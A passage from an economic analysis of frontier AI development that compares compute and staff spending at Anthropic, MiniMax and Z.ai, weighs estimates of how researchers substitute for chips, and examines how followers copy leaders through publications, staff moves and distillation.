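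The 71% is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 70% for the whole of 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate of total costs for that year looks too low. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, puts the 2025 operating loss at more than $8 billion, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the filing, gives revenue of $4.6 billion. These figures imply costs of at least $12.6 billion, nearly $3 billion more than Epoch AI estimated. Part of the difference may be depreciation, because Epoch AI used a loss figure that excludes it. The compute share for 2025 was about 77% if all the extra money went on compute, and about 54% if none did. The shares for MiniMax and Z.ai both fall within that range, so we can't tell whether Anthropic spent a larger or smaller share of its costs on compute than they did that year.

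Stock-based pay also complicates the comparison. Anthropic's adjusted results for the first half of 2026 exclude it, along with charges for donated stock, which makes them about $2.3 billion better than the official results. If all of that was stock pay counted under personnel, Anthropic spent only about $0.8 billion in cash on staff, or 6% of its remaining costs. The true figure is probably higher, since some of the $2.3 billion was for donations. Epoch AI's figures for MiniMax and Z.ai also include stock, so the table at least uses the same measure for all three companies. But the accounting cost of stock rises and falls with a company's valuation, and Anthropic's valuation has risen enormously.

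Anthropic's staff share also fell sharply in the following quarter, to about 10% of operating costs, roughly half of what it had been in the first half of the year. Staff cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter, or $107,000 per employee per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*), while total operating costs were $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The staff figures imply about 5,300 employees, which matches the reported headcount for the end of September (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*).

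Anthropic had rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This lowered the staff share of its costs, even though Anthropic hadn't found a way to do research with fewer people. It also recorded a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. Without that charge, the staff share would have been about 11%.

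Accounts for a single period also leave out money that a company has promised but not yet spent. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about 140 times its yearly staff bill, so compute will probably make up a growing share of its costs unless pay or headcount rises enormously.

### Pay

The shares look similar at the three companies even though pay is very different. An Anthropic employee costs nearly eight times as much as one at MiniMax or Z.ai. This ratio is approximate because it compares 2026 with 2025 and uses end-of-period headcounts, which understate the cost per person at companies that are hiring. It also averages over all staff, although salespeople and researchers earn different amounts. If we exclude all $2.3 billion of possible stock pay, an Anthropic employee costs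 about $340,000 a year, only twice as much as one at the Chinese companies.

Low pay makes the followers look less dependent on people than they are. If MiniMax had paid its 385 employees at Anthropic's full rate, staff would have made up 58% of its costs instead of 15%. At Z.ai, the same change would have raised the share from 23% to 70%. These percentages illustrate how much pay affects the split, but they aren't realistic, because neither company could have afforded that many people at those wages.

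Comparing compute with headcount avoids the problem of pay. Anthropic spends about $3.6 million a year on compute for each employee, roughly six times as much as MiniMax and eight times as much as Z.ai. Some of that gap might be due to the figures' different dates, since Anthropic's compute budget grew quickly. But the gap was large in 2025 too. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent about 28 times as much on compute that year as MiniMax, at yearly rates, and about 18 times as much as Z.ai. Even the 5,300 employees Anthropic had in September 2026 were only 14 times MiniMax's staff and 6 times Z.ai's.

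Companies with small teams, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have fewer people than Anthropic, but their shortfall in compute is much larger, so they have less compute per person. The real gap may be even wider because American export controls limit which chips companies in China can get, so a dollar may buy less useful compute there.

Talent may have replaced chips, since these companies came close to the frontier with much less compute per person. But we would expect the same result if following takes less compute than leading. The followers are also still behind, so whatever they used in place of chips didn't make up the whole shortage. The pay gap is hard to interpret. Some of it reflects lower wages in China, and some reflects the rise in Anthropic's valuation, but Anthropic may also be paying more for people who are better at the work. If so, headcounts exaggerate how much labour the followers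 have.

The split also depends on which costs are included. If DeepSeek paid its 100 to 150 engineers as much as MiniMax and Z.ai pay their staff, the engineers would cost $16 million to $25 million a year, three to four times the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3. But SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent fund owned $1.6 billion of servers, which would lose about $440 million in value in a year at the rate that Cottier and colleagues assumed. Even if only a quarter of that was for developing models, it would be over four times the cost of the engineers.

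### Spending on an input and the value of having more of it

These figures suggest that compute is a bigger financial obstacle than staff for a follower. MiniMax spent nearly four times as much on compute as on staff, and Z.ai nearly three times as much, so a new company with a similar plan would need to raise most of its money for compute. Epoch AI found that most of the research compute at both companies went on things other than final training runs, so the new company would have to budget for more than the final run.

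How a company divides its spending between staff and compute doesn't show how much it would gain from an extra researcher or an extra chip. Two companies could each spend $300 million on compute and $100 million on staff. At the first, researchers might wait weeks to run their experiments, so hiring another would mostly lengthen the queue. At the second, chips might sit idle because the researchers have run out of promising ideas. Despite their identical spending, the first would benefit far more from extra chips and the second from extra researchers.

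Under ideal conditions, the shares spent on people and compute would indicate how much each contributes to progress. A company that could buy as much of each as it wanted, at fixed prices, would shift money between them until the last dollar spent on each brought the same progress. If it then spent three times as much on compute as on people, we could infer that a 1% increase in compute would help about three times as much as a 1% increase in staff.

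AI companies don't work under those conditions. Franzen reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more compute than cloud providers were willing to supply. Chinese companies can't legally buy the best American chips at any price, and few people anywhere have experience building a frontier model. When a company can't get all the chips it wants, the last dollar it spends on chips is worth more to it than the last dollar it spends on staff, and compute's share of its spending understates how useful more chips would be. A shortage of experienced researchers has the opposite effect. Companies also spend money on compute for future customers and on sales staff, neither of which has much to do with research.

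Better evidence would come from cases where only one input changed much, such as a company that lost access to chips but kept its researchers.

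## Can good researchers make up for a shortage of compute?

Researchers can get more from a small supply of chips by choosing experiments carefully, running them on small models and stopping the unpromising ones early. But some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, and researchers can't always tell which by reasoning alone. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a *production function*, a formula for how much output given amounts of inputs will produce. For AI research, the inputs are research labour and research compute, and the output is the pace at which methods improve.

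### Production functions

The simplest common version is the Cobb-Douglas function:

research effort = compute^γ × labour^(1−γ)

The exponent γ (gamma) sets how much compute matters. At γ = 0.45, 10% more compute raises research effort by about 4.4%. Because the formula multiplies compute and labor, a laboratory can always make up for a shortage of compute with enough people, although the number needed may be unrealistically large.

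In that formula the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is always one. The constant-elasticity function, or CES, allows other values:

research effort = [γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is above one, a laboratory with many researchers and few chips is in a fairly good position. If σ is below one, its few chips cap its progress, however many people it hires.

The table applies these formulas to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. It assumes that 1% more of either input would help the leader equally (γ = 0.5).

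| Elasticity (σ) | Follower's speed with as many staff as the leader | Staff the follower needs to match the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% of the leader's | no number is enough |
| 0.71 | 24% | no number is enough (the ceiling is 57%) |
| 0.83 | 28% | 81 times the leader's |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times |

The elasticity has an enormous effect on whether the follower can close the gap by hiring. If the follower has the same staff as the leader, the elasticity only moderately affects how fast it moves, except at the very bottom of the range.

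Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put research effort inside a larger formula that allows for two more effects:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

Here A is the quality of a company's methods and θ (theta) is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most one, and a value below one represents the penalty for working in parallel. This penalty arises because researchers duplicate each other's work and some experiments can't start until others have finished. If λ is 0.5, four times the research effort brings only twice the progress. The penalty is largest for the leader, which has the most people and chips to coordinate, so it narrows a small follower's disadvantage.

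The exponent φ (phi) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If φ is below one, each doubling in the quality of methods takes more effort than the one before, as Bloom and colleagues found in other fields. This rising difficulty also favours followers, even those that copy nothing, because they are working on the easier improvements that the leader has already made.

### Two estimates from the same data

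Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of people and chips for the research it wanted to do. In that case, the way the mix responds to prices reveals the elasticity:

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

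Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to wages. If σ were one, a company would double its compute per employee each time wages doubled relative to the price of compute, so the split of its spending between compute and labour would stay the same. If it more than doubled its compute per employee, σ would be above one.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. At that value, each doubling in the price of labour relative to compute goes with a sixfold rise in compute per employee. People and chips would be good substitutes, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader by employing two and a half times as many staff.

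The other version of their model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. It measures the supply of these experiments by dividing research compute by the compute used to train the company's models. This version gave σ = −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra chips.

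The two versions give different results because one uses the price of a single operation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Companies devoted a growing share of their money to compute. In the raw-compute version, they were switching towards an input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when two goods are good substitutes. But the models were growing faster than compute was getting cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment was rising. In the frontier-experiments version, companies were therefore spending a growing share on an input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

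There are only 27 yearly observations, and much of the data is guesswork. The headcounts, from the business database PitchBook, include sales and operations staff. For many of the years, the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. No company published its research compute for the whole period, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute in every year, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio were constant, but any change over time could badly distort the frontier-experiments estimate. With a fixed ratio, the number of near-frontier experiments can't vary. The frontier-experiments version also explains 98% of the variation in the data, but the close fit is weak evidence for it because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

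Whitfill and Wu reran both versions with other choices of data. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, they estimated 2.30 for raw compute and −0.01 for frontier experiments. Using only the years from 2020, they estimated 1.49 and −0.77. They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but one change to how they calculated compute prices cut the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, which is below one, so people and chips would no longer be good substitutes. The frontier-experiments estimate was never far above zero, but the problem with the fixed ratio affects every check.

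The method also works only if companies chose the cheapest mix of researchers and chips, which shortages of chips or experienced researchers can prevent. A reader of an early draft guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its research chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. If so, 1% more researchers would raise output about two and a half times as much as 1% more chips, and a company minimising its costs would spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on chips. But OpenAI reportedly spent less on salaries in 2024 (about $700 million) than on research compute ($1 billion). The guess could easily be wrong, and it concerns a different company, but if it is roughly right, the companies' spending is a poor guide to the elasticity.

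Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They suggest randomly varying how much labour and compute research teams get, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Are factories a good guide to AI research?

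There is more data on other industries. A 2014 study of American factories by Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7. If AI research were similar, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could never match it by hiring more researchers.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) gives several reasons to expect AI research to be more flexible than a factory. The essay is about how much AI systems could speed up research with a fixed stock of chips, but many of its points also apply to human researchers.

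Factory studies usually measure what happens within a year or so, before managers have had time to reorganise. If a factory doubles its workers without adding machines, the workers get in each other's way at first, but over the years the company finds ways to use them. Long-run estimates of the elasticity are therefore higher, and often close to one. Chinese developers have had several years to organise their research around scarce chips, so the long-run estimates probably fit them better.

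The studies also cover only about a twofold variation in the ratio of labour to capital. Davidson considers it very bold to extend the results to changes of a thousandfold or more. Applying them to a follower's tenfold shortage of compute is a smaller extrapolation, but it still goes well beyond the data.

Another gap in the factory evidence is that it covers hiring more workers but not better ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if the true figure is near that, an exceptional team could make up for a large shortage of chips.

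Davidson's last main objection is that the factory estimate, an elasticity of about 0.7, implies that even an unlimited number of superhumanly clever researchers could make AI progress only about six times faster on today's chips. Davidson finds any limit below tenfold implausible, given how much such researchers could gain from better-designed experiments and more efficient code. This is a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers rather than a measurement.

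Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. That estimate matters a lot for what vast numbers of AI researchers might achieve, but it is little help to a small company. At those values, according to the table above, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would still need between 10 and 81 times the leader's staff.

Davidson also doubts that the number of near-frontier experiments limits progress. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer of these experiments. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. Researchers may instead have become better at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

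A commenter on the essay argued against low elasticities. Compute for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-millionfold in 13 years, while frontier research labour had grown perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. If people and chips were poor substitutes, labour would have become a severe bottleneck and companies would have had little use for more chips, yet they keep buying them. Davidson found this persuasive against the raw-compute version. The argument is weaker against the frontier-experiments version, because the number of large experiments a company can run has changed much less.

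### A follower with a tenth of the compute

Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, is a Cobb-Douglas function, so it sits at the top of Davidson's range. It gives these results for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute:

- With equal staff, it advances at 0.1^0.45, or about 35% of the leader's rate.
- To match the leader, it needs 10^(0.45/0.55), or about 6.6 times the staff.
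- With only a fifth of the staff, it advances at 0.1^0.45 × 0.2^0.55, or about 15% of the leader's rate.

The exponents are Greenblatt's guesses. Greenblatt also calls exponents of 0.3 or 0.7 for compute "somewhat plausible" in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, get about 0.67 by assuming that compute's exponent equals its share of research spending. The doubts about Whitfill and Wu's method also apply to that assumption.

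| Exponent on compute | Speed with equal staff | Staff needed to match the leader | Speed with a fifth of the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50% | 2.7 times | 16% |
| 0.45 | 35% | 6.6 times | 15% |
| 0.67 | 21% | about 107 times | 13% |
| 0.70 | 20% | about 215 times | 12% |

The number of staff needed to match the leader is very uncertain, but the last column hardly changes. A follower that is short of both people and chips does badly whichever input matters more. Some real followers are worse off than the one in the example. By the figures in the previous section, MiniMax had about a twenty-eighth of Anthropic's compute budget in 2025 and less than a tenth of its staff.

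The figure of 6.6 times the staff is a minimum, because the labour term in Greenblatt's formula measures how fast people work, not how many there are. Doubling everyone's speed helps much more than doubling the headcount, since extra people have to coordinate. If speed-equivalent labour grows only with the square root of headcount, so that quadrupling the staff is equivalent to doubling their speed, the follower would need about 43 times the leader's staff to keep up. But being small would also hurt the follower less. With a fifth of the leader's staff, it would advance at 23% of the leader's rate instead of 15%.

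If a follower does its own research at 15% of the leader's rate but stays a steady distance behind, the formula implies that about 85% of its improvement in methods comes from elsewhere. Greenblatt attributes roughly a third of AI progress to larger training runs and two thirds to better methods. If the follower's training runs grow as quickly as the leader's, then those runs and its own research together would let it progress at about 43% of the leader's overall pace. More than half of its progress would still have to come from elsewhere, most obviously from copying.

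This conclusion depends on leaving out diminishing returns, as Greenblatt deliberately does. If ideas instead get harder to find, and the follower copies nothing and always has 15% of the leader's research effort, its effort would always equal the leader's at some earlier date. It would therefore repeat the leader's progress after a delay. That delay is the time the leader's effort takes to grow about sevenfold, which is about 21 months if effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calculations.

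A follower this short of people and chips should be nearly two years behind without outside help. Recent estimates put open-weight models three to seven months behind. A steady lag that short is therefore much better evidence of outside help than steadiness alone, which isn't enough to show it.

The example assumes that researchers at the two companies are equally good. If the follower's researchers were several times more productive, they could keep the lag short without copying or other outside help. DeepSeek's core team does seem to be exceptional. But the leaders also compete for the best people, and Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. It would be surprising if the leaders' researchers were much worse on average. The example also assumes that each unit of compute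 is equally useful at both companies, though some argue that scarcity teaches people to use compute better.

### Does scarcity breed efficiency?

ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates remarks from a Beijing conference in January 2026, where Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, asked whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor. Lin estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China, and thought that rich companies sometimes waste chips on models that turn out to be useless. In his view, poor companies have to design their algorithms and computing systems together to get the most out of both, while rich ones have little incentive to do so.

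DeepSeek's work on attention is probably the best example. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each new token to the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the model keeps a cache of information about every earlier token. With a long document, this cache becomes very large, and searching it takes a lot of computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that merges the cache entries for neighbouring tokens into compressed ones. Some layers then use only the most relevant compressed entries, while others compress more heavily and use them all. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 27% as many operations per token and 10% as much cache as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2.

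DeepSeek went further a few months later. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model in which several layers share one cache and the main cache uses four-bit numbers. The cache takes up 890 bytes per token, 1/437 as much as in DeepSeek's first model.

Most of these large savings come from running a finished model on long inputs. They don't reduce the compute needed to discover a better training method by a factor of 437. They do help research indirectly, because reinforcement learning involves running the model many times, and because compute saved on serving customers can be used for experiments. That could be valuable in China, where Lin said delivering existing services used up most of Qwen's compute.

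V4.1-Flash is also evidence of more efficient training. Before post-training, it roughly matched the larger V4 model in knowledge, reasoning and coding while using about a quarter as many parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on about a third more data, so training probably took around a third as much compute. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* credits better data as well as the new design, and acknowledges that the model still trails the largest models on tasks that need expert scientific knowledge.

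It is hard to tell how much of this is due to DeepSeek's shortage of compute. Anthropic and OpenAI spend billions of dollars on running their models, so they have a strong reason to look for similar savings, but they publish much less about how their models work. DeepSeek's efficiency therefore gets more attention than theirs. Publishing its methods also weakens DeepSeek's advantage, since the leading labs can adopt them. Epoch AI points out that if a method helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold.

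Many of the methods that AI companies now use could have been invented with relatively little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips. The experiments in the original transformer paper ran on a single machine with eight older chips and took about 4 × 10^19 operations, while pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 80,000 times as many.

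A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Many of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, so their inventors didn't have to train a model to check that it still worked. A talented team with few chips can do this sort of work well, and DeepSeek's engineering includes a lot of it. Barnett concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

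That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation, but a company also has to pay for failed attempts and for later tests of whether the method still helps at scale. The catalogue also omits secret methods and everything after pre-training. The compute used to develop the more demanding innovations grew by a factor of about two and a half each year, faster than chips got cheaper. If this continues, a typical innovation of this kind will need about 10^24 operations by 2028, nearly a third of the compute used to pre-train V3. A company like DeepSeek could afford a few projects of that size, while a leader could run many and keep whichever worked.

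Recent Chinese models show why testing at scale matters. DeepSeek wanted to use hyper-connections, a published way of passing more information between a model's layers, but training often became unstable when it stacked many layers. It had to put mathematical limits on the connections before they would work in V4. Moonshot used a training method called Muon to roughly double what its models learned from each token, but it had to fix instability before it could train its trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Both companies solved these problems with far less compute than the leaders have. But they still needed models large enough for the problems to appear, and careful reasoning could not have entirely replaced those tests.

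Some methods also help more as models grow, so a researcher who tested one only on small models might reasonably discard it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that progress in pre-training methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale, but 2.5 a year at frontier scale. At those rates, the compute needed would fall about 3.4-fold over three years for a company with small training runs and nearly 16-fold for one at the frontier.

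Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which both had plenty of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws (which predict how performance improves with size) and reasoning models. Compute may not have been decisive, because they also had many of the best researchers. Companies with more compute may also be more cautious in some ways, since a risky design that fails in a huge training run wastes a lot of money. But the record of OpenAI and Google makes it hard to believe that a shortage of compute is an advantage overall.

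Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, drew a similar distinction at the Beijing conference. In ChinaTalk's translation, Yao says that once someone has shown that an approach works, Chinese teams can reproduce it within months and often improve on it with very few chips. Yao was much less sure that they could pioneer a new approach, and attributed this partly to a preference for safe problems as well as limited compute.

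## How much of the leader's work can a follower skip?

Leading developers run many experiments that fail. If a follower could learn which ones worked, it could go almost straight to the final training run. The savings would depend on how the leader divides its research compute between experiments and final runs, and on how much of what it learns reaches the follower.

### The cost of searching

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, according to an estimate by Epoch AI. The estimate starts from documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September, which put the year's spending at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. If the cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

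Epoch AI then estimated that OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on the final training runs for the models it released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. Most of this probably went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of around $400 million.

Denain and Wu made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai, whose listing documents give their research compute spending. They estimated the cost of each final run with this formula:

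cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training and less for reinforcement learning, and used the same range of prices as for GPT-4.5. They ran the calculation 50,000 times with random values from these ranges. They also matched each period's spending to models released a quarter later, because companies pay for the work months before a release.

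| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Other research compute per dollar of final runs | $9.40 | $3.40 | $7.10 |

A follower that could skip the whole search would spend nearly all its research compute on final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai both spend a much smaller share on them. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, as we'd expect from a company that learns from others, but Z.ai's is about the same as OpenAI's.

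Even MiniMax's result is uncertain. About 40% of its estimated final-run compute went on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That is somewhat too low, because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. But the $141 million may leave out a quarter's spending, which would make the share too high. It almost exactly matches the figure Epoch AI gives elsewhere for MiniMax's research compute in just the first nine months of 2025, but Denain and Wu compared it with a full year of models. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its figure for research compute leaves out hardware that it owns.

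The final run's share of compute is also an imperfect test of copying. A follower that trains on a stronger model's outputs may need a smaller final run, and the compute it uses to prepare that data counts as other research, so it could copy a great deal and still have a low share. It might also use the compute it saves to run its own experiments.

The followers spent far less in absolute terms. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute other than final runs, roughly 41 times as much as MiniMax and 24 times as much as Z.ai, even though the figures for the two Chinese companies are mostly from a year later. Their models were weaker than OpenAI's, but they clearly didn't have to repeat all of OpenAI's research to build competitive ones.

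### What copying costs in other industries

Economists have tried to measure the cost of copying since 1981, when Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published a study of 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Mansfield (1984) reports in *R&D and Innovation* that imitators spent on average about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long.

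Copying costs varied widely around the averages. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that for about half the products, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what innovating had cost. For one product in seven, it cost at least as much as innovating, often because the innovator's patents didn't disclose know-how gained from years of work on related products. Nobody had yet copied 14 of the products, so the researchers relied on the innovators' estimates of what copying them would cost.

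Patents did little to stop imitators. Firms thought a patent typically raised the cost of copying by 11%, and competitors copied about 60% of successful patented products within four years. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying easier by forcing the innovator to reveal how the product worked. AI companies also rely mainly on secrecy, but keeping a method secret does little to protect a product whose outputs anyone can buy and study.

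Mansfield's finding that imitation costs 65% as much as development can't be assumed to apply to AI models, because his costs include factories, equipment and marketing, which an imitator can't avoid. For an AI model, the hardest part to avoid is the final training run, which takes only about a tenth of the leader's research compute. A follower could reach Mansfield's average by skipping 39% of the search. MiniMax and Z.ai spent far less than 65% of what OpenAI did, so they either skipped much more of the search or settled for less capable models, and probably did both.

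The 70% figure for time covers the period from the start of the imitator's own research to its launch, not its lag behind the innovator. If a leader took two years to develop a model, a follower that started work on the day of its release and needed 70% as long would launch about 17 months later. AI followers are usually much quicker than that, partly because they don't wait for the release. By then they already have staff, chips and half-finished models, and they are often working on similar ideas.

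### Papers, people and proof that it works

The cheapest way for a follower to copy its rivals is to use the methods they publish. If they also publish a model's weights, the follower can skip pre-training. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who wanted to teach a model to reason like o1 could start from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B instead of training a large model from scratch. But a company that starts from published weights depends on what other developers choose to release, and the leaders rarely release their best models.

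Leaders can adopt a follower's published methods too, but the follower may have more to learn, because the leader has usually solved more of the problems that the follower still faces. How much the follower learns depends on how much the leader reveals, and the leaders now publish far less than DeepSeek does.

Unpublished know-how travels mostly with people. A researcher who changes jobs may remember which ideas failed, so the new employer doesn't have to test them. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to companies with much less compute, such as the French developer Mistral, and Yao Shunyu moved from OpenAI to Tencent. People also move the other way, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some transfers are illegal. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies,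 according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

When a leader announces a result, even a follower with no inside information learns that it is possible, and often roughly how the leader achieved it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after the first one did.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a good test of how much a follower can achieve with only an outline of the leader's method. A small team of academics produced a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. They knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention, worked from aligned sequences of related proteins, and predicted the final structure directly. They didn't know the detailed design or how DeepMind had trained it. On a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about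 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, RoseTTAFold used half as much compute.

The academics got most of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy from a sketch of its method, but their predictions still fell about twice as far short of a perfect score as AlphaFold 2's did. DeepMind published the full method on the same day that their paper came out, so other followers didn't have to work out the rest themselves. Training AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10^21 operations, roughly a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. A university team could afford to copy it, but none could afford to copy a current frontier language model.

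Reasoning models are a more relevant case. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. OpenAI had said that o1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but it hid the model's full reasoning from users and didn't publish the method. Epoch AI has heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the result in about two weeks. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would put DeepSeek more than four months behind.

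DeepSeek could move quickly because turning V3 into R1 took, by its own figures, only about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3. A company that had a good base model and knew that reinforcement learning would work could try the idea many times with the compute needed for one pre-training run. A breakthrough that required a new and much larger base model would be slower to copy, however well the follower understood it.

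Research on other industries suggests that these spillovers are real but moderate. Epoch AI cites a study that found a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other companies working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. Market value isn't the same as technical progress, so the comparison is loose.

### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, a "student" model learns from all the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" assigns to possible next tokens. At each position in a text, training tries to reduce

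loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. If the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "therefore" 35%, the student learns from both at once.

An outsider usually sees only the token that the teacher picked. The formula then shrinks to

loss = −log p(student) for the chosen token

Training a student model on text written by a teacher model uses the same calculation as pre-training. The student learns less from each token than it would if it were also given the probabilities the teacher assigned to the alternatives, but developers can make up for that with more text.

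Companies collect several kinds of output, most obviously answers to hard questions, ideally with the reasoning behind them. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them, producing 10,750 training examples in two languages. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write material in languages other than Chinese, then scored and refined it before training smaller Qwen models. Another team, from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan, had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working together on programming problems.

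Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) adds two less obvious uses of a stronger model. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Distillers may also ask a model to write tens of thousands of tasks for their own models to practise on. In both cases the distiller's model learns by trial and error, and the stronger model supplies the tasks or the grades.

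Distillation can require little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. At $10 per million tokens, that much text would cost $40,000. The next table compares this with the traffic that Anthropic has attributed to four Chinese companies. It assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a guess by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models.

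| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Compared with the R1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.4 times |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | 9 times |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | 33 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion | 72 times |

These amounts are tiny beside the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, but they are large for post-training, where a few billion well-chosen tokens can change how a model behaves. Lambert thinks the amount attributed to MiniMax could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. At $10 per million, those tokens would have cost about $1.3 million, or 1% of MiniMax's research compute spending. DeepSeek's total is too small to explain much, at least if Anthropic found most of it, though DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies' models.

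### What the student learns

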